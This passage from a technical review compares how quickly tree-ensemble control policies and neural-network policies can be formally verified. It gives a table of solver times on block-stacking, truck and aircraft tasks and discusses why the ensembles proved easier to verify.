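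One version of the program evaluates an ensemble tree by tree and stops as soon as the remaining trees can't change the decision. In one example, an action leads another by 13 points and the two remaining trees can close the gap by at most 7 and 5 points, or 12 in total, so the program skips them. Another version works out the policy's choices only for the states it has reached. It was the fastest on most of the larger tasks, and its times are in the last column.

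| Task and type of ensemble | Trees | Depth limit | Predicate abstraction | Symbolic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, boosted | 5 | 4 | 7 s | 3 s |
| 6 blocks, boosted | 20 | 8 | 3,153 s | 138 s |
| 6 blocks, random forest | 10 | 10 | 2,118 s | 12 s |
| 8 blocks, boosted | 30 | 8 | 12,140 s | 1,459 s |
| 8 blocks, random forest | 30 | 15 | unsolved | unsolved |
| Trucks, boosted | 10 | 4 | 1,075 s | 2 s |
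| Aircraft parts, random forest | 20 | 6 | 26 s | 4 s |

Predicate abstraction solved 26 of the 30 problems, and this version of symbolic search solved 27. The version that stops early solved the random forest for 8 blocks in about 81 minutes, while a simpler variant that always evaluates every tree took 72 minutes. Only one policy was not solved by any method. Schubert and Höller did not test neural policies, so their results add to the evidence about ensembles but do not provide another measurement of the gap between trees and networks.

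### Why were the ensembles faster?

Verifying a sum of trees is NP-complete once the trees have depth 2, and all of these trees could be deeper than that. Why was verifying them so much easier than verifying the networks?

Many of the ensembles were small, which is part of the explanation. Twelve of the 30 had only five trees. Five trees of depth 4 have at most 16⁵ combinations of leaves, about a million, which a computer could check one by one. By comparison, a single hidden layer with 64 neurons has 1.8 × 10¹⁹ conceivable activation patterns. But size doesn't fully explain the result, because symbolic search also verified an ensemble of 30 trees of depth 15, which could have about 10¹³⁵ combinations.

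The box structure probably also helps. When a solver narrows a box until it meets one leaf per tree, the ensemble's output in that box is constant, and the solver has made no approximation. When a solver splits a network, each undecided neuron still adds error to the bounds on the output, and these errors can grow from layer to layer. The features may also matter, because most of the tasks use whole numbers from a small range. A feature with eight possible values has only seven useful thresholds, however many trees test it.

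Some of the best evidence for a real difference comes from nuXmv, a verification program that isn't specialised for machine-learning models. Jain and colleagues found that it could verify many of the ensembles and was sometimes faster than predicate abstraction. For neural policies, its only success was finding unsafe runs in the truck task. The ensembles' advantage therefore doesn't depend entirely on a solver like Veritas.

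A specialised solver still makes a large difference. When Jain and colleagues replaced Veritas with the general solvers Z3 and Gurobi, verification took at least ten times as long on all but the smallest block-stacking problems. They verified the networks with Marabou, which is also specialised, but they ran it on CPUs and didn't test the competition's leading solvers, which use GPUs. A faster network solver might have narrowed the gap.

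The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of model. Switching from predicate abstraction to symbolic search cut the verification time for the same boosted truck policy from 1,075 seconds to 2. This policy is unsafe, and symbolic search finds the failure after a single step. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the only ensemble that took longer to verify than its network was one for this task. With symbolic search, this exception might not have appeared.

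The trees and networks being compared also compute different functions. For each boosted policy, the researchers could choose from 60 combinations of tree depth, number of trees and learning rate. In most tasks they picked the one with the highest reward, and the smaller ensemble in a tie. They didn't do a similar search for the network that was easiest to verify. In the robot task, one network was unsafe, but the ensembles that imitated it were safe because they turned at the last step instead of driving into the wall. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence of training. A faster proof for such an ensemble doesn't show how hard it would be to verify the same behaviour in a network.

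When Chang and colleagues converted networks into trees that compute the same function, verification was at most 21 times faster, whereas speedups of orders of magnitude have been reported for trees that only imitate a network. The two results come from different tasks and solvers, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of imitation. But they are consistent with part of the larger speedup coming from imitation, which can produce simpler functions.

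All of these experiments involve fairly small control tasks, and the ensembles' advantage may not extend to harder ones. In the half-cheetah task, where a simulated robot has to run, a tree learned in the 2018 work had 9,757 nodes and still earned 4% less reward than its network. Ensembles can also be slow to verify when there are many features. The solver SILVA could not finish every query about handwritten digits for an ordinary ensemble, while α,β-CROWN answered many queries on larger colour images within a 100-second limit.
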